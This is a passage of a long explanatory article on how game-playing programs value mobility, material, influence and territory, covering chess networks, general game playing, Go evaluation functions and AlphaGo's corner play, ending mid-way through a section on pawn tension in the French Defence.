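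Leela could find the forgotten moves again by searching. In a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it found the correct first move 53.7% of the time when it searched eight positions and 99.1% of the time when it searched 2,048. A program that searches can therefore play sacrifices that it would reject using its network alone. Most of these sacrifices lead to a quick win, so they differ from giving up a pawn for lasting activity.

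To find out why the network rejected the moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favoured various Stockfish 8 concepts, including mobility. They calculated the change that each legal move would make to a concept and averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities:

preference = Σ (probability of move × change in concept)

Suppose three legal moves change mobility by +30, 0 and −10 hundredths of a pawn, and the layer gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The preference is 15 + 0 − 2, or +13. Choosing at random would give about +7, so this layer favours mobility.

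The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats, but they also made the network much stronger. In a tournament without search, the full network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 for play based on the layer before the last.

Sandmann and colleagues then calculated, for each concept, which change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for it, and added or subtracted that change while the network was choosing a move. Reducing the preference for limiting the opponent's threats had the largest effect, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same change recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects. This is evidence that the preference for safety helps cause the mistakes.

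The same procedure gave less striking results for mobility. Sandmann and colleagues randomly split the puzzles in half 200 times, each time choosing the most effective concept on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen concept was always related to threats or king safety, never mobility. But puzzles are a poor test of mobility's value, because each has one clearly best move, often a capture, check or sacrifice, and a player can solve it without considering how many moves will be available later.

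A better test would raise or lower a network's preference for mobility and have the altered versions play thousands of ordinary games against the original. If versions with a lowered preference lost more games than versions with random changes of the same size, the preference would be helping the network win. The experimenter would also need to check that the change had not affected how the network treats material or king safety, since the activations that respond to mobility may respond to those too. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues report such a match.

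## Does a mobility rule work in games a program has never seen?

A program that seeks more legal moves usually plays better than one with no rule, but in many games another simple rule works better, and in a few, seeking fewer moves helps. The broadest evidence comes from general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. Nobody can write an evaluation function for the game in advance, so the program must build its own.

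*Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) describes the first competition of this kind, which nine teams entered in 2005. Each program received the rules as logical statements, had a fixed time to analyse them, and then had to move within a separate time limit. The organisers replaced the names in the rules with arbitrary words, so a program couldn't recognise a game from a word such as "king". AlphaZero also began with only the rules, but it could train on one game for hours.

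### Piece values from mobility alone

An earlier program, Barney Pell's Metagamer, played a narrower class of games that included chess, checkers and shogi. *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes a generator that invents new games of this class by randomly choosing features such as board size and types of movement. Metagamer had to work out from the rules what each piece was worth.

Pell (1993), in *deriving piece values from mobility*, an online discussion, describes three kinds of mobility:

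- Dynamic mobility is the number of moves a piece has in the current position.
- Static mobility is the number of moves it would have on an otherwise empty board.
- Eventual mobility counts every square the piece could ever reach on an empty board, with less credit for squares that take more moves.

Pell's figures for eventual mobility fit a rule that halves a square's credit with each move needed to reach it. A rook can reach 14 squares in one move and the other 49 in two. With full credit for the square it stands on, the total is 1 + 14/2 + 49/4 = 20.25, which matches Metagamer's figure.

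Metagamer calculated each piece's value from mobility alone. It added the piece's static and eventual mobility from its best square to the averages of both over the whole board. The queen came to 95.7, the rook to 68.5, the bishop to 44.7, the knight to 39.9 and the pawn to 5.6. This is the usual order, although many players rate bishops and knights equally.

The bishop and knight are closer in eventual mobility than in the number of moves they have at once. A bishop averages 8.75 moves on an empty board and a knight only 5.25, but a bishop can never leave squares of one colour, so the knight has the higher eventual mobility, 11.8 to 10.9 on average. The pawn is rated much too low, at about an eighth of a bishop instead of a third, partly because these figures leave out the value of promotion.

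### Clune's model of payoff, control and termination

Clune's *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (2007) extended the idea to games that need not resemble chess. His program reduced each game to three quantities: the likely payoff, the difference in mobility (which he called control) and the chance that the game was about to end.

The program first searched the rules for things it could measure. It might count the black kings on the board, add up the distances from the pieces to the last row, or calculate what fraction of a winning line a player had completed. It then played random moves to collect sample positions and kept the features with high stability:

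stability = variance over all sample positions / average squared change between successive positions

If a feature has a variance of 8 and an average squared change of 0.5, its stability is 16. If the average squared change is also 8, its stability is 1. Clune reasoned that a feature that fluctuates a lot from move to move is a poor guide to who is winning.

The program then built three functions from the stable features:

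1. Payoff, P, estimates the final score from 0 to 100. It uses only features that affect the rules for scoring.
2. Control, C, estimates Red's legal moves minus Black's, divided by the largest total for both players in any sample position.
3. Termination, T, estimates the probability that the position is the end of the game.

If Red has 12 moves, Black has 9 and the largest total in the sample is 30, control is (12 − 9)/30, or 0.1. The divisor stays the same throughout a game, so a lead of 4 moves to 1 counts as much as a lead of 15 to 12. Iago's formula for Othello would have given the 4-to-1 lead a far higher score.

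During play, the program predicted control from stable features, such as the number of kings, instead of counting moves. It based these predictions on a regression over the sample positions. The control term therefore often rewarded pieces that tend to bring mobility, whether or not they could move at the time.

Clune combined the three functions by treating the rest of the game as a lottery. With probability T the game ends now and Red receives P. Otherwise it continues, and Red receives a mixture of P and a score based on control:

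v = T·P + (1 − T)((50 + 50C)·SC + SP·P)

SC and SP are the stabilities of control and payoff, scaled to add up to 1. The expression 50 + 50C puts control on the same scale as payoff, so equal mobility is worth 50 points. The formula should favour mobility early in the game and payoff near the end.

### One position early and late

Cylinder checkers is checkers on a board whose left and right edges join. Unlike ordinary checkers, it awards points according to the difference in pieces. The game ends after 50 steps or when a player cannot move. After ten minutes of analysis, the program produced these functions for Red:

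- P = 50 + 10 × (Red's total pieces − Black's total pieces)
- C = 0.087 × (Red's kings − Black's kings) + 0.042 × (Red's ordinary pieces − Black's ordinary pieces)
- T = 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before step 50)
- SP = 0.341 and SC = 0.659

Suppose Red is one ordinary piece ahead and the players have equal numbers of kings. Payoff is 60, and control of 0.042 converts to 52.1 points. If the game continues, the position is worth 0.659 × 52.1 + 0.341 × 60 = 54.8 points.

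| | Step 10 | Step 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left | 40 | 2 |
| T | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| Value if the game ends now | 60 | 60 |
| Value if the game continues | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| v | 54.8 | 55.2 |

The value barely changes because T never rises above 0.083. T starts at −0.017, but a probability can't be negative. If T had reached 0.9 by step 48, the value would have been 59.5, much closer to the 60 points Red would receive if the game ended there.

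The same problem affects kings. A king and an ordinary piece count equally in the final score, but a king adds more control. Replacing an ordinary piece with a king therefore adds 1.5 points to the program's evaluation at step 10, which is reasonable because a king may help Red capture more pieces. At step 48 it still adds 1.4 points, although Red has almost no time left to use the king. Search reduces this error because the program uses the actual final score whenever it can search to the end of the game.

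Control has almost twice the weight of payoff in this formula, but it contributes less to the value of an ordinary piece. If the game continues, an extra piece adds 3.4 points through payoff and 1.4 through control.

### Chess without a material term

In chess, the program found no stable feature that affected the scoring rules, because checkmate depends on how the pieces are arranged around a king. Its evaluation function therefore consisted entirely of control. After two hours of analysis, the program valued a queen at 0.097, a rook at 0.092, a bishop at 0.042, a knight at 0.039 and a pawn at 0.004. It also added 0.022 for each extra empty square on the player's own back row, probably because pieces become more mobile when they leave it.

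Nobody had told the program that a queen was worth more than a pawn. It had learned only how the pieces affected the number of moves in random games, and that was enough to recover their usual order. The distances between them are less accurate, as scaling each queen to 9 makes clear:

| Piece | Usual value | Metagamer, from mobility | Clune's control term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 9 | 9 |
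| Rook | 5 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Bishop | 3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Pawn | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With these values, a program would give up nine pawns for a knight. But the order of the other pieces suggests that mobility and material are closely related. Mobility may also be more than a by-product of having more pieces, since part of a piece's value comes from the moves it can make.

In Othello, by contrast, the program found no stable feature that predicted control, so it dropped mobility altogether. Strong Othello players go to great lengths to keep safe moves, so this result doesn't show that mobility is unimportant in the game. Legal moves depend on how discs line up, which the simple counts that the program took from the rules probably didn't capture.

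The payoff function that remained rewarded corners and edges. It weighted one corner at 3.361 and the opposite one at 0.789, even though the board is symmetrical. The difference presumably came from chance in the sample of random games.

Clune tested each evaluation function against a rule called early payoff, which scored a position as if the game had just ended:

| Game | Average score with Clune's functions | Average score with early payoff | Difference |
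|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Racetrack Corridor | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Othello | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Cylinder checkers | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| Chinese checkers | 42 | 30 | 12 |

Early payoff is a reasonable rule in cylinder checkers, where it counts pieces, and the margin there was fairly small. In Othello it maximises discs, which is a notoriously bad mid-game strategy. In chess it hardly distinguishes between positions until somebody wins, so the perfect score shows only that rough piece values beat almost no evaluation.

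The scores are even weaker evidence about mobility. The functions for Othello and Chinese checkers contained no control term, so mobility can't explain their success. The function for Racetrack Corridor, a race in which players also build walls, had one, but its weight was only 0.271. Clune reports no match against a copy of the player without the control term.

### Fluxplayer's accidental mobility rule

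Fluxplayer, which won the 2006 competition without a general mobility term, measured how close a position came to satisfying the logical conditions for winning and for ending the game (Schiffel and Thielscher, *Fluxplayer*, 2007). If winning required three facts to be true, a position with two of them true scored higher than a position with only one. Fluxplayer avoided ending the game until it had met the conditions for winning.

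In some games this produced a mobility rule. If a game ends when a player has no legal move, each additional move puts the position further from that ending, so a program designed to prolong the game will prefer positions with more moves. Fluxplayer generally played poorly in games where the winning condition gave it no way to tell one position from another. But many of those games ended when no moves were left, so it could at least compare positions by mobility, which helped.

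### Why random playouts replaced the formulas

From 2007, the winning programs no longer relied on formulas of this kind. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, estimated the value of a move through playouts, which are games played to the end with partly random moves. The main reason, given by Finnsson and Björnsson in *Simulation Control in General Game Playing Agents*, is that a program using playouts doesn't have to invent an evaluation function for an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, and a badly chosen function can make a program pursue the wrong objective.

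CadiaPlayer did not divide its playouts equally among the available moves. At each position near the start of a playout, it chose the move with the highest value of

Q + 40 × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the move's average result on a scale from 0 to 100, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the program has tried the move. After 100 visits, a move tried 60 times with an average of 55 scores 66. A move tried 10 times with an average of 48 scores 75, so the program tries the second move again in case its early results were unlucky.

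Playouts can reward mobility even though they contain no mobility term. A random choice is unsafe one time in six when ten of a player's twelve moves are safe, but two times in three when only one of three is safe. Unlike the random leaf scores in Beal and Smith's experiment, playout results also depend on who wins, so extra moves raise a position's value only if they help in that game.

One weakness of the method is that the number of playouts a program can run in a given time varies widely between games. *Ludii* (2019), which describes a system for playing hundreds of board games, reports 108 random playouts per second for Stratego and 175,525 for Yavalath.

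Random play can also miss the value of material. *Learning Simulation Control in General Game-Playing Agents* (Finnsson and Björnsson, 2010) reports a test of CadiaPlayer on Skirmish, a chess-like game in which players try to capture as many pieces as possible. A version that learned piece values from its playouts, then used them to choose captures, won 96% of 300 games against a version that chose playout moves at random. Whatever mobility contributed to the random playouts, it did not make up for the lack of piece values.

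In *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing*, Schiffel (2011) saw the growing use of such guidance as evidence that programs still needed to acquire knowledge about each game. Clune also added playouts to his program, which chose between the two methods at the start of a game.

### Mobility across 695 games

*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* compared simple scoring rules in 695 games from the Ludii system. All the games had at least two players, who took turns and could see the whole position. Programs using different rules played one another with a two-ply search. The study also included the reverse of every rule, so one program sought the most legal moves and another the fewest.

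| Rule | Average win rate | Games in which it was the sole best rule |
|---|---|---|
| More pieces | 62.09% | 181 |
| More legal moves | 57.75% | 65 |
| More legal moves with distinct destinations | 57.59% | 53 |
| Every position scores zero | 48.52% | 0 |
| Fewer legal moves with distinct destinations | 44.70% | 6 |
| Fewer legal moves | 43.58% | 13 |

A program that sought more moves won about nine percentage points more of its games than one that scored every position as zero. This is good evidence that mobility is useful well beyond chess and Othello, because the researchers changed the rule a program followed and measured the effect on its results. Some of the effect may come from things that accompany extra moves, such as extra pieces.

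Mobility was the sole best rule in only 9% of the games. This slightly understates its importance, because the two ways of counting moves are so similar that they often competed for first place. Together they were best in 118 games, or 17%. The win rates also depend on the other rules in the comparison, half of which were reversed and mostly bad, so mobility's 58% win rate doesn't mean it would win as often against a well-designed program.

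A two-ply search is very shallow. A mobility rule might help less in a deeper search, which could find the benefits of extra moves without the rule, or it might help more, because the deeper search could avoid the tactical mistakes that a simple move count encourages.

A program may use mobility best by deciding from a game's rules when to rely on it. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each playing rule's win rate from features of a game's description, such as whether it used dice or a track. Choosing the playing rule with the highest predicted win rate won 71.03% of games on average, compared with 62.09% for always seeking more pieces. They also suggest that material and mobility combine well in many games, but they tested each playing rule only on its own.

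### Evaluation functions written by language models

Prompting a language model is now another way to obtain an evaluation function for an unfamiliar game. *Strategist* (2024) describes a system in which a prompted model writes a function that estimates a position's value with little computation and no simulations. A search program can then use that function to evaluate the leaves of its search tree.

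Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, also had a model translate the rules into a working program. They could check this program against records of actual play, but they had no correct position values to check an evaluation function against, so they had the model write several functions and chose the best by tournament. Across ten games, four of them newly invented, the resulting player matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine.

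Much of this approach's advantage comes from search. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a player that used playouts in a model-written version of Connect Four won 29 games and lost one against the same model choosing moves directly.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used large language models to improve both the search routine and the evaluation functions over many generations. They tested the search routines on more than 400 games, including 360 computer-generated ones. The new routines usually ranked above established ones, but they could not make up for a weak evaluation function. Even against specialised programs on their easiest settings, the system scored 32–41% in Othello and at most 7% in chess.

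Li and colleagues gave every search routine in each comparison the same evaluation function, so their results don't show how much a mobility term would add. A language model that includes mobility in its code would also be weaker evidence than a self-taught network that learns to favour it, because the language model's training data probably included text saying that mobility matters.

### When running out of moves decides the game

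In some games, a player who cannot move loses, so mobility is part of the goal rather than a proxy for it. Combinatorial game theory, the mathematical study of games without chance or hidden information, usually assumes this rule. Late in such a game, the board often splits into separate regions, some of which only one player can use. The player with more spare moves then wins.

Amazons often ends with the players in separate closed regions, each using up spare moves until one runs out and loses. Each turn, a player moves a piece and then permanently blocks one square, so a region with nine empty squares provides at most nine moves. Suppose White can make nine moves in one region and Black can make seven in another. White wins no matter who moves first, because Black runs out sooner. If both have seven, the player who must move first loses. The difference in spare moves is an exact evaluation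 function for these positions.

The player with more legal moves can have fewer spare moves. Suppose White has five legal moves but playing any one of them removes the other four, while Black has one legal move that makes a second available. White then has only one spare move to Black's two, so Black wins whoever starts.

A contested region can be worth a fraction of a move. If White can move in a region to leave nothing for either player, and Black can move there to leave White with one spare move, the region is worth half a spare move to White. Two such regions exactly balance one spare move for Black, so whoever moves first loses.

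Spare moves become a disadvantage in misère play, where a player who cannot move wins. White, with nine spare moves to Black's seven, now loses because Black runs out first. The board and the legal moves are the same in both versions, so a program cannot identify the better position by counting moves alone and must also take account of the winning condition.

Choice can still be useful in misère play. Suppose White can enter a region by a route that uses one move or one that uses three. White can take the long route when spare moves are valuable and the short one when they are harmful. With perfect play, an extra option never hurts a player who already has a legal move, because he can ignore it. In misère play, it can hurt a player who would otherwise have no move, because he would have won without it.

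## How do Go programs weigh influence against territory?

Modern Go programs estimate the chance of winning from the whole board instead of weighing influence and territory separately. A wall of stones or a secure corner matters only as far as it changes that estimate. Earlier programs calculated influence with fixed formulas, which often credited a player with points that the opponent could still take.

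### Corner points for an outside wall

The 3-3 invasion is a common example of the choice between influence and territory. White has a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge of a corner, and Black plays diagonally beneath it on the 3-3 point. Columns are lettered from the left and rows numbered from the bottom, so White's first stone is at D4. One textbook sequence is: Black C3, White C4, Black D3, White E3, Black E2, White F2, Black D2, White F3, Black B4, White B5, Black B3, White C5.

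| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | · | ○ | ○ | · | · | · |
| 4 | · | ● | ○ | ○ | · | · |
| 3 | · | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| 2 | · | · | · | ● | ● | ○ |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Black (●) has a safe group and about eight points of territory, and it is Black's turn to play elsewhere. White (○) has no territory yet but has a wall facing the rest of the board. According to DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, players had long considered this sequence unsuitable for the opening because it gives White too much influence. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

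### What a wall is worth

Black's territory is worth eight points whatever happens elsewhere. White's wall is worth a lot if the left side and the bottom are empty, because White can build a large framework there or attack any black stone that enters. The wall is worth little if Black already has safe groups in both areas. It can even be a weakness if it has no room to form a safe group, because the opponent can attack it.

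Go players advise against using thickness to surround territory directly. The opponent will avoid playing close to a strong wall, so moves that close off the area in front of it gain little. If White spends three moves enclosing 15 points, ten of which Black would have conceded anyway, those moves gain only five points. White usually does better to chase a weak black group towards the wall and take points elsewhere while Black defends it.

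Plaat quotes a similar argument from a commentary on the Lee match. One of AlphaGo's moves helped White make territory on the right, but White was already strong there, so a black invasion would not have been worth much.

### Zobrist's spreading function

According to *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), the first Go programs relied entirely on influence functions. Each stone radiated influence that weakened with distance, positive for one colour and negative for the other. In Many Faces of Go, influence was proportional to 1/distance, while in Go Intellect it apparently halved with each extra step. A stone's influence four steps away would then be a quarter of its full strength in Many Faces of Go and a sixteenth in Go Intellect.

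Albert Zobrist's program, from the late 1960s, was the first to beat a human player, though only an absolute beginner. Bouzy, in *Mathematical morphology applied to computer go*, describes its rule:

1. Give every black stone a value of +64, every white stone −64 and every empty point 0.
2. Each positive point adds 1 to each of its neighbours, and each negative point subtracts 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run four times.

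Applied to a lone white stone at D4, the rule gives the corner these values (without their minus signs):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 76 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

C3, the 3-3 point, gets nothing in the first round because none of its neighbours has a value yet. It gets 2 in the second round, 2 in the third and 4 in the fourth, for a total of 8. Among the empty points, only those directly next to the stone score higher. Yet Black can invade at C3 and take the corner. The function measures how close White's stones are, but not whether Black could make a safe group among them.

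Zobrist counted points as territory if their influence value was above a certain threshold. Bouzy thinks that Zobrist's function identifies influence much as human players do, but that applying a threshold to it does not identify territory. With a threshold of 5, for instance, a single stone in the middle of an empty board would be credited with 12 points of territory.

Another problem is that influence functions change smoothly with distance, while moving a stone by one line can greatly change what a player controls. In the online discussion *influence concensus map*, Elom quotes another player's doubts on this point. A contributor to *Influence in go* (2012) noted that programmers still had not agreed on an influence function decades after Zobrist.

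### Bouzy's dilation and erosion

Bouzy kept Zobrist's idea of spreading values outwards and added a way of trimming them back. For Black's positive values, the two operations are:

- Dilation: if a point is zero or positive and has no negative neighbour, add the number of its positive neighbours.
- Erosion: subtract from each positive point the number of its neighbours that are zero or negative, stopping at zero.

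White's values follow the same rules with the signs reversed. After d dilations, the program carries out d(d − 1) + 1 erosions. Bouzy chose this number so that a lone stone in the middle of the board ends up with no territory, which corrects one of the faults in Zobrist's method.

GNU Go's *Another approach to Moyos* works through an example with two black stones on the same line and one empty point between them. It uses three dilations and therefore seven erosions:

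| Point | Start | After 3 dilations | After 4 erosions | After 7 erosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stone | 128 | 136 | 136 | 132 |
| The gap between them | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Directly above or below the gap | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Just beyond either stone | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The gap gains 2 in each of the first two dilations, from the stones on either side. In the third it gains 4, because the points above and below are now positive too. The erosions then work inwards from the edge of the positive area and remove everything outside the stones before they reach the gap, so the program counts the gap as one point of black territory.

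That is generous, because White can still play in the open space above and below the gap to try to separate the stones. The method also requires the program to remove dead stones first. If the program mistakes a doomed wall for a safe one, it will credit the wall with territory.

The number of dilations and erosions sets the scale. GNU Go, a free program, used five dilations and 21 erosions for territory but only ten erosions for a moyo, a large framework that might become territory. Four dilations and 13 erosions often gave poor results when territory reached as far as the sixth line. GNU Go's developers thought the method's main defect was that they could not tune it.

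Bouzy reports that the method matched human judgement of territory almost perfectly. His program, Indigo, still placed 10th of 17 at the Ing Cup in 1998 and 13th of 16 in 1999, though those results also depended on the rest of the program.

### Turning influence into expected points

GNU Go later used a different calculation, described in GNU Go's *Influence Function*. If w is White's influence at a point and b is Black's, its first estimate of White's territory there is

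((w − b) / (w + b))³

If White's influence is 30 and Black's is 10, the result is 0.5³, or one-eighth of a point. If White's is 38 and Black's is 2, it is 0.9³, or about 0.73 of a point. Cubing makes a moderate lead in influence count for very little territory.

The program then reduced the estimate where both sides had little influence, and lowered each point's value to the smallest among its neighbours. The lowering greatly reduced the territory counted in areas open on several sides, such as the space in front of a wall. To value a possible move, the program recalculated the whole board and took the difference in expected territory. Corners and walls therefore had values in the same unit, and the program combined these values with separate bonuses for strengthening or weakening groups.

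GNU Go's developers dealt with the 3-3 problem by hand. Where a player had a handicap stone (a stone placed before the game to help the weaker side), they added a source of enemy influence at the 3-3 point beneath it. They also added sources in the middle of wide gaps along the edge. A separate search looked for ways to break into large territories that the influence function had wrongly counted as safe.

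This approach became harder to improve as special cases accumulated. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) explains that GNU Go's hand-written patterns could interact unpredictably, so adding one to fix a mistake could make the program weaker.

### A single estimate of winning chance

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, has no formula for influence. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that, like AlphaZero's, produces move probabilities and a value v between −1 and +1. The estimated chance of winning is (v + 1)/2.

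Suppose Black can take the corner, for a value of +0.04, or stay outside, for a value of −0.02. These values correspond to winning chances of 52% and 49%, so the program should take the corner. With another black stone on the left side, the value of staying outside might rise to +0.08, making it the better choice. The program compares whole boards, so it does not need a general point value for a wall.

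Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned about influence and territory without any human games. After three hours of training, it played mainly to capture stones, much as a beginner would. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups alive. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The estimates are not exact. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, quoted in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, observe that a perfect network would give every position a winning chance of 0%, 50% or 100%. A value of 52% therefore includes the network's uncertainty. The network also gives no reasons for its estimate. *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2022) calls this kind of knowledge "an opaque mass of pure associations".

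### KataGo's ownership and score predictions

KataGo, an open-source program, also chooses moves mainly by their estimated effect on the chance of winning, but Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained its network to make two kinds of prediction that are easier to interpret. One is ownership, a number between −1 and +1 for each point on the board, where +1 means that the player to move will certainly own the point at the end of the game. The other is the final score, including a probability for each possible margin.

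Ownership predictions help the network learn from its mistakes. Suppose Black loses a game because a wall on the left never produced any territory. The result alone shows that the network overestimated Black's chances, but not which area it overvalued. The ownership predictions will have been most wrong on the left, so training can correct the network's evaluation of that area directly.

Wu tested whether predicting ownership and score helps by training a version without those predictions for about two days. With the same amount of self-play, it reached 1139 Elo, compared with 1329 for the full version. It needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach 1139. Wu removed both predictions together, so the test does not show how much each one helped.

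Ownership also expresses influence as a number. If 20 empty points in front of a wall each have an ownership of +0.3, they add six points to the player's expected margin. The network can lower those numbers when a nearby enemy group is safe, which a fixed spreading rule cannot do. However, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's ownership output serves only to speed up training, so the program does not choose moves by adding up ownership.

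The move with the highest expected margin can also differ from the move most likely to win. A certain two-point win is better than an even chance of winning by 14 or losing by 6, although the gamble averages a four-point win.

Score estimates are still useful for studying games. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) defines the effect of a move as the change in the estimated score. If Black's estimated lead falls from 1.5 points to −0.5 after Black builds a wall, the move has lost two points, even if no territory has changed hands.

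### The new corner sequences

AlphaGo began to play the 3-3 invasion early in the game, which conventional theory rejected. DeepMind explains that AlphaGo's innovation was to leave out some of the textbook exchanges. In the sequence above, Black could do this by stopping after White's move at F3. White then has no stones at B5 and C5, so the wall is weaker on the left. Black's corner is less secure, but Black can later finish it or escape along the left side. Black has gained territory while giving White only moderate influence.

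DeepMind reported in 2017 that at least one professional had already tried this in an official game. Professionals also copied a variation of the "Magic Sword", a complicated family of corner sequences. AlphaGo, playing White, often took territory and let Black build a powerful wall in return, then approached the wall from outside. If Black did not reinforce the wall, White could attack it. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, won a tournament game with this line.

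AlphaGo Zero's training gives some independent evidence, because it started without human games. Silver and colleagues recorded which corner sequence it played most often at different stages:

| Training time | Most frequent corner sequence |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | A weak corner move |
| 47 hours | The 3-3 invasion |
| Later | A new variation, previously unknown |

The program therefore found the invasion for itself but did not settle on it. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a speaker recalls that AlphaGo Zero discovered many sequences that professionals had used for years, then discarded some of them for its own, which top players now study. The sequence a program plays most often at any one time may therefore not be the correct way to play.

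### What changed in professional play

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the professionals' decisions improved significantly after 2016, when such programs arrived. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how players, who had previously learned mostly from one another's tournament games, turned to studying with programs instead.

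Better moves need not mean more territorial ones, however. A study of how players handle unsettled positions comes closer to the question. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period. They represented each position as a network of groups and contested areas:

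1. KataGo predicts the ownership of every point.
2. The researchers add a stone at a randomly chosen empty point and see how the predictions change.
3. They repeat this many times and link groups and areas whose predictions tend to change together, giving more weight to those close to each other.
4. They calculate the network's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when many parts of the board depend on one another.

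This measure rose over the period, so professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than before. That fits AlphaGo's tendency to leave a corner unfinished. Among players of different ranks, however, the stronger ones had lower values, so the rise does not look like a simple effect of greater skill.

The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that this coincided with early programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. This is a weak explanation, because those programs had not reached professional strength and, according to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, few players paid them much attention. The measure peaked in 2016–2019, which is more consistent with an influence from AlphaGo, but something else must have started the rise.

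The measure also does not show whether players changed their minds about large frameworks, because it rises both when a player invades a framework and when two groups race at close range to capture each other.

### Do the programs prefer territory?

The early 3-3 invasion and the Magic Sword variation both give AlphaGo secure points and its opponent a wall. In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which gained only four points of territory on the side and made White strong outside. Go players have a saying that the second line brings only defeat. These examples might suggest that the program favors territory and gives little weight to influence.

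But AlphaGo also sometimes favoured influence over territory. DeepMind describes a game in which AlphaGo had little secure territory and White held three corners, but AlphaGo's stones had influence across the whole board. AlphaGo made an exchange that strengthened White's position in order to improve its own prospects elsewhere. The commentary Plaat quotes also praises AlphaGo's control of the centre, where territory is hardest to secure.

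The second-line game makes sense in light of the rest of the board. AlphaGo's stones kept two parts of White's position apart, and it then wore down White's influence from the top and bottom until it had a winning advantage. DeepMind concludes that the value of influence "depends entirely on context". DeepMind developed AlphaGo and chose which games to discuss, so its account shows that AlphaGo could play both ways but not how often it did.

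A general preference for territory also doesn't easily explain AlphaGo Zero's self-play. A 3-3 invasion requires an opposing stone on the 4-4 point, and the same network plays both sides. If the network had rated the side with the wall as much worse off, it should have stopped opening at the 4-4 point. But at 47 hours of training the invasion was its most common corner sequence, which suggests that it rated the trade of corner territory for a wall as roughly even.

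Human games give a little more evidence. Territory is easiest to make near the edge, so if programs had taught players to value territory above all, players should now play closer to the edge. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals played slightly farther from the edge after 2016 than before, and that Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, played at a similar distance to the humans. Distance from the edge is a crude measure, though, because a move aimed at territory and one aimed at influence can be only one line apart.

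Go programs seem to judge each wall more accurately than human players, who seem to have overvalued some walls by treating them alike. This explanation fits the evidence better than a bias towards territory does. A stricter test would be to place the same finished corner on thousands of different boards and have strong players or programs play the games out. If a network were biased towards territory, the side with the corner would win less often than the network predicted.

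### Positions that Go networks misjudge

A network that judges influence better than people do can still misjudge some positions. AlphaGo misjudged one in the fourth game against Lee, the only game it lost to him. Researchers later trained programs to find such errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that these programs could beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by steering it into unusual positions.

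In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some protected against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same broad class as the old ones.

These failures matter less for the choice between a corner and a wall, which comes up in nearly every self-play game, so training has many chances to correct the network's mistakes. They are a better reason to doubt the network's estimate in positions unlike those it trained on, even when it gives one side a 99% chance of winning.

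## When does it pay to delay a commitment?

Delaying a commitment helps when a player will soon know more about which option is best and the opponent can't spoil the options first. It is usually a mistake in the part of the board where the next move gains the most. Chess and Go teachers offer plenty of advice on when to delay, but there is very little data on how often it helps, and the best study of chess programs does not show that delay wins games.

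### Capture, advance or wait

In chess, tension is a standing possibility of exchange that neither side has yet carried out. The French Defence produces it after two moves each. White has pawns on d4 and e4, Black has pawns on d5 and e6, and White's e-pawn and Black's d-pawn can capture each other. Lichess describes a centre like this as being in a "liquid state", because each way of resolving it leads to a different structure:

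- **Capture.** White takes on d5 and Black recaptures with the e-pawn. The e-file opens, the pawns become symmetrical, and Black's bishop on c8 can now come out, because the pawn on e6 no longer blocks it.
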